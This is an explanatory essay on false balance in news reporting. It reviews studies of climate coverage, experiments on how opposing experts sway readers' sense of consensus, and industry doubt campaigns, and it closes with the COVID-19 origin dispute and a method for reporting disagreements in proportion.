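False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for it in 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 articles that dealt with human causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the Boykoffs considered closest to what climate scientists thought. Most articles in 1988 and 1989 had reflected the scientists' view. Balanced articles became common only from 1990, as the subject grew more political and a small group of sceptics gained influence.

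The Boykoffs also examined newspaper coverage of possible remedies. They found that 78% of the relevant articles gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists and international agreements had called for mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had misrepresented the science but objects that the Boykoffs confused what scientists had found with what governments ought to do. The objection is fair, because climate scientists can estimate how far a cut in emissions would limit warming, but whether a government should force people to make the cut also depends on who would pay for it.

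The 2004 figures are out of date, though people still cite them as current. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, about 6% were falsely balanced, and about 4% denied or played down the human contribution. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since the later one included letters and editorials, but the difference between their results is too large to ignore. Some conservative newspapers, such as Canada's *National Post*, were significantly less accurate than the others.

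False balance still occurs in coverage of other subjects. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the medical evidence, finds it in reporting on the American president's warning in September 2025 of a link between the painkiller and autism. Reporters presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### How readers respond to two opposing experts

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. Three gave claims for a link between vaccines and autism, claims against it, or both, and the fourth was about something else. Readers of the article with both were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism. They were also more likely to think that medical experts were divided, and this belief seemed to explain their uncertainty.

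Those readers had no way to tell how many experts were on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people that information for four statements on which a panel of American economists had voted.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax reduces emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
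| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with its percentages. Some also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and Koehler told them he had deliberately chosen one from each side. People who read the comments thought the economists agreed less about the carbon tax and taxi fares, even though they could see the exact figures. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to how people saw the two issues that divided the panel.

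Koehler found a similar but modest effect in three experiments with film reviews. The effect was largest in the experiment where participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the film, which suggests that opposing comments matter more when people pay attention to them.

These participants seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from the way Koehler chose the comments. If a producer always books one guest from each side, listeners will hear a dissenter whether 3% or 50% of specialists dissent. By Bayes' rule, they then can't infer from the dissenter's presence how many specialists agree with him. Koehler suggests that people don't discount a comment enough for how it was selected, or that the conflict itself makes them feel uncertain.

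### Whether stating the weight of evidence helps

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter describes both views but also says which one most experts hold. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When fairness is flawed*, tested this in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian claims made people think that experts agreed less, whether or not the contrarian was an expert, and even when the mainstream view was presented too. But people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimates of expert agreement, and some of their beliefs became more accurate. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that readers use the expert consensus if they are reminded of it.

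This result and Koehler's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Koehler compared people who saw the figures and the comments with people who saw the figures alone. A statement about expert opinion can leave readers better informed than before, even if opposing comments keep them from learning as much as they would have from the statement alone. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions (2016)* likewise reports that such statements reduced some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims can cause.

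How a programme conveys the weight of evidence matters. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports on 887 people who watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Inviting five supporters of vaccination and one opponent, instead of three of each, did not reduce the damage from the opponent's claims. Warning viewers about false balance before the discussion did reduce it, whether or not anyone on the programme answered the claims. The researchers caution that this may hold only for highly educated people, such as university students.

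Telling people about a consensus may not fully protect them from a misleading claim they see later. In the first experiment analysed in *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025), 207 Americans learned that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. A week later, half of them saw a discredited petition on which more than 31,000 supposed scientists denied it. That half then estimated the agreement among climate scientists at 83%, while the others estimated it at 90%. In a second experiment with 755 people, the petition also slightly reduced support for action on climate change. But the petition was misinformation rather than a balanced article, and reporters who accurately quote a real dissenter may do less harm.

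Hearing from a critic does not always change people's opinions. *Public controversy and citizens’ attitude formation about animal research* describes three experiments in which critical statements by experts hardly affected what people thought of research on animals. Opinions about animal research depend largely on moral values, so readers may have had less reason to defer to an expert. There is stronger evidence that false balance distorts people's beliefs about expert agreement than that it changes their opinions on policy.

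### How campaigns exploit fairness

An organisation may be able to delay public action on a scientific finding, without disproving it, by persuading reporters that scientists are still arguing about it. In January 1954 American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to support research into smoking and health. A 1969 internal memo from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson includes the words "Doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry used sponsored research to keep a debate going and told journalists that fairness required reporting both sides.

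The method works because a reporter on deadline often can't judge a technical claim but can quote an opponent, which also protects the reporter from looking partisan. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 plan by opponents of climate policy, including large oil companies, to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on reaching journalists. One measure of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

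Campaigners can use the same approach outside the news. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* examines a legal case over a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, in north-west England. The developer's central claim was that the mine would have no overall effect on the climate, partly because offset schemes could compensate for its emissions. The study argues that such claims opened a debate the evidence did not justify.

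Bad motives do not prove a claim false, whether it comes from a campaign or an individual. But a campaign's motives do change what a reporter can infer from the existence of dissent. If a company pays for twenty sceptical studies, their number partly reflects its budget, so the reporter needs to know who paid for them and whether scientists without that funding have reached the same result.

### Whether dissent can harm science

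Manufactured doubt may also damage research itself. In a 2015 article, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that climate scientists had lost time answering the same objections again and again, and that personal attacks could make them avoid some questions or understate their results. Biddle and Leuschner proposed four conditions that together identify harmful dissent from a hypothesis, for example that a chemical is dangerous:

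1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
4. The producers and the public are largely different people.

Regulators may wrongly restrict a safe product, which would harm producers, or wrongly permit a dangerous one, which would harm the public. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt discusses a case in which researchers suspected that bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, acted like the hormone oestrogen. Some industry-funded tests used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, so they would probably have found no harm even if the chemical was dangerous.

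Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that no proposed criteria reliably distinguish harmful dissent from useful dissent. Scientists disagree about standards, and good critics sometimes have to challenge those standards. People also disagree about which consequences are severe and whether a risk is fair. Institutions that tried to discourage harmful dissent might also suppress valuable criticism and lead researchers with honest doubts to keep quiet. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think other scholars exaggerate how much dissent explains public resistance to policies. People may resist because they distrust scientists or have different values, and silencing dissenters would address neither cause.

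This seems a strong argument against using the four conditions to decide who may speak. An editor can still reject the rat study on the second condition alone, because the rat was unsuitable no matter who paid for the test. The other conditions explain why the mistake matters and where to look for similar ones, but they don't show that a study is wrong.

### The opposite error

Reporters who fear false balance may leave out real disagreements. Pielke argues in *Climate Journalism is Broken* that the "balance as bias" thesis has been so successful that climate reporting now usually includes only voices that support the preferred story. The study by McAllister and colleagues cannot settle whether he is right, because they checked what newspapers reported about the causes of climate change. An article can be accurate about those causes while ignoring a real dispute about heatwaves or energy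 policy.

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* supporting their colleagues in China and condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Readers could apply that phrase both to people who thought the virus was a weapon and to people who suspected a laboratory accident. The signatories declared no competing interests, although one of them, Peter Daszak, had helped organise the statement and led an organisation that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him in June 2021.

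In March 2021 a joint team from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) called a laboratory accident an "extremely unlikely" origin of COVID-19. Two months later, 18 scientists replied in a letter to *Science* that an accident and natural spread from animals were both still viable. They complained that only 4 of the 313 pages in the team's report dealt with a possible accident. They asked for a proper investigation, without saying that an accident had happened. The same month, Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made.

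Michael Worobey, who had signed the letter, later led a study that favoured natural spread. He and his colleagues reported in 2022 that most of the earliest known patients had lived near the Huanan market in Wuhan, including patients with no known connection to it. Critics answered that doctors may have looked hardest for cases near the market. Other researchers found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in market samples that also contained the virus, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

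The case for an accident is also indirect. The Wuhan institute collected and studied related viruses from bats that live far from the city. In 2018 some of its scientists and their American partners proposed giving such viruses a feature that the pandemic virus also has. The American agency they approached refused to fund the project, and nobody has shown that the work took place.

Rootclaim, a company that uses probabilities to analyse disputed questions, concluded that COVID-19 was much more likely to have come from a laboratory than from natural spread. Its founder, Saar Wilf, debated the question with Peter Miller, who had studied the evidence in his spare time, and each staked $100,000. They argued for about fifteen hours before two scientifically trained judges whom both had accepted. In February 2024, both judges decided in favour of natural spread. Rootclaim blamed the debate's format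 and did not change its conclusion.

The judges heard far more detail than any news audience would, and both speakers had time to check each other's claims. The judges' verdict is therefore better evidence than the applause after a television debate. But there were only two judges, and they could assess only what the debaters knew, which excluded any records China had not released.

In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO reported that the available evidence suggested the virus that causes COVID-19 spread naturally from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at laboratories in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin. In January 2025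 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely, while several other agencies had leaned towards natural spread.

The origin of COVID-19 is still unproven. In a survey that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts put the chance of natural spread at 77% on average and the chance of a research accident at 21%. A reporter would misrepresent these experts by dismissing an accident as a conspiracy theory or by describing them as evenly divided.

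### Reporting a dispute in proportion

A reporter can avoid both errors by working through a dispute in this order:

1. Split the question into separate claims.
2. Report what specialists think of each claim and what they base it on.
3. Give each view space in proportion to its support.
4. Disclose the relevant interests of the people on every side.
5. Report disagreements about values separately.

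The first step in reporting on the origin of COVID-19 is to separate the claim that the virus escaped from a lab by accident from the claim that it was developed as a weapon. American intelligence agencies disagree about the accident but agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. A headline such as "Did the virus come from a lab?" covers both claims, so evidence for an accident can make the weapon claim seem better supported than it is.

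For the second step, the reporter should give the percentage of surveyed experts who agreed and add that they had not seen the records the WHO's advisory group asked for, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

How much space to give a view is partly a matter of judgement, because an unfamiliar idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one. A view held by 2% of specialists may need only a sentence, while an accident that experts give a 21% chance of happening deserves a serious explanation. *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse* finds false balance in British and American reports on a proposal to let COVID-19 spread until enough people were immune, even though the reports showed that most officials and academics rejected it. The reports gave a few scientists with impressive credentials so much attention that the proposal seemed to have more scientific support than it did.

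Readers also need to see the weight of evidence beside the claim. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives said they were building 40 new hospitals. According to a study that Terzian quotes, the BBC's fact-checkers found that this was untrue and published their finding on its website, but the main television news only presented the claim alongside the Labour leader's rebuttal. Viewers who never visited the website did not learn that the BBC had found the claim untrue.

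Reporters should disclose relevant interests on both sides. A report on the *Lancet* statement should have mentioned Daszak's connection with the Wuhan institute, and a report on the debate should mention that Wilf had staked money and his company's reputation on a laboratory origin. Reporters should also state each side's case as its supporters would. They should not improve a dissenter's argument without saying so, because that can make people who criticized the original version look unfair.

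Whether governments should restrict research that makes viruses more infectious is a separate question from how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Someone who thinks it began in a market may still want strict limits because a future laboratory accident could kill millions, while someone who suspects such an accident caused it may oppose limits because the research might help prevent the next pandemic. They may disagree about how likely each outcome is, which specialists can help estimate. They may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a programme could give both sides equal time on that question without false balance.
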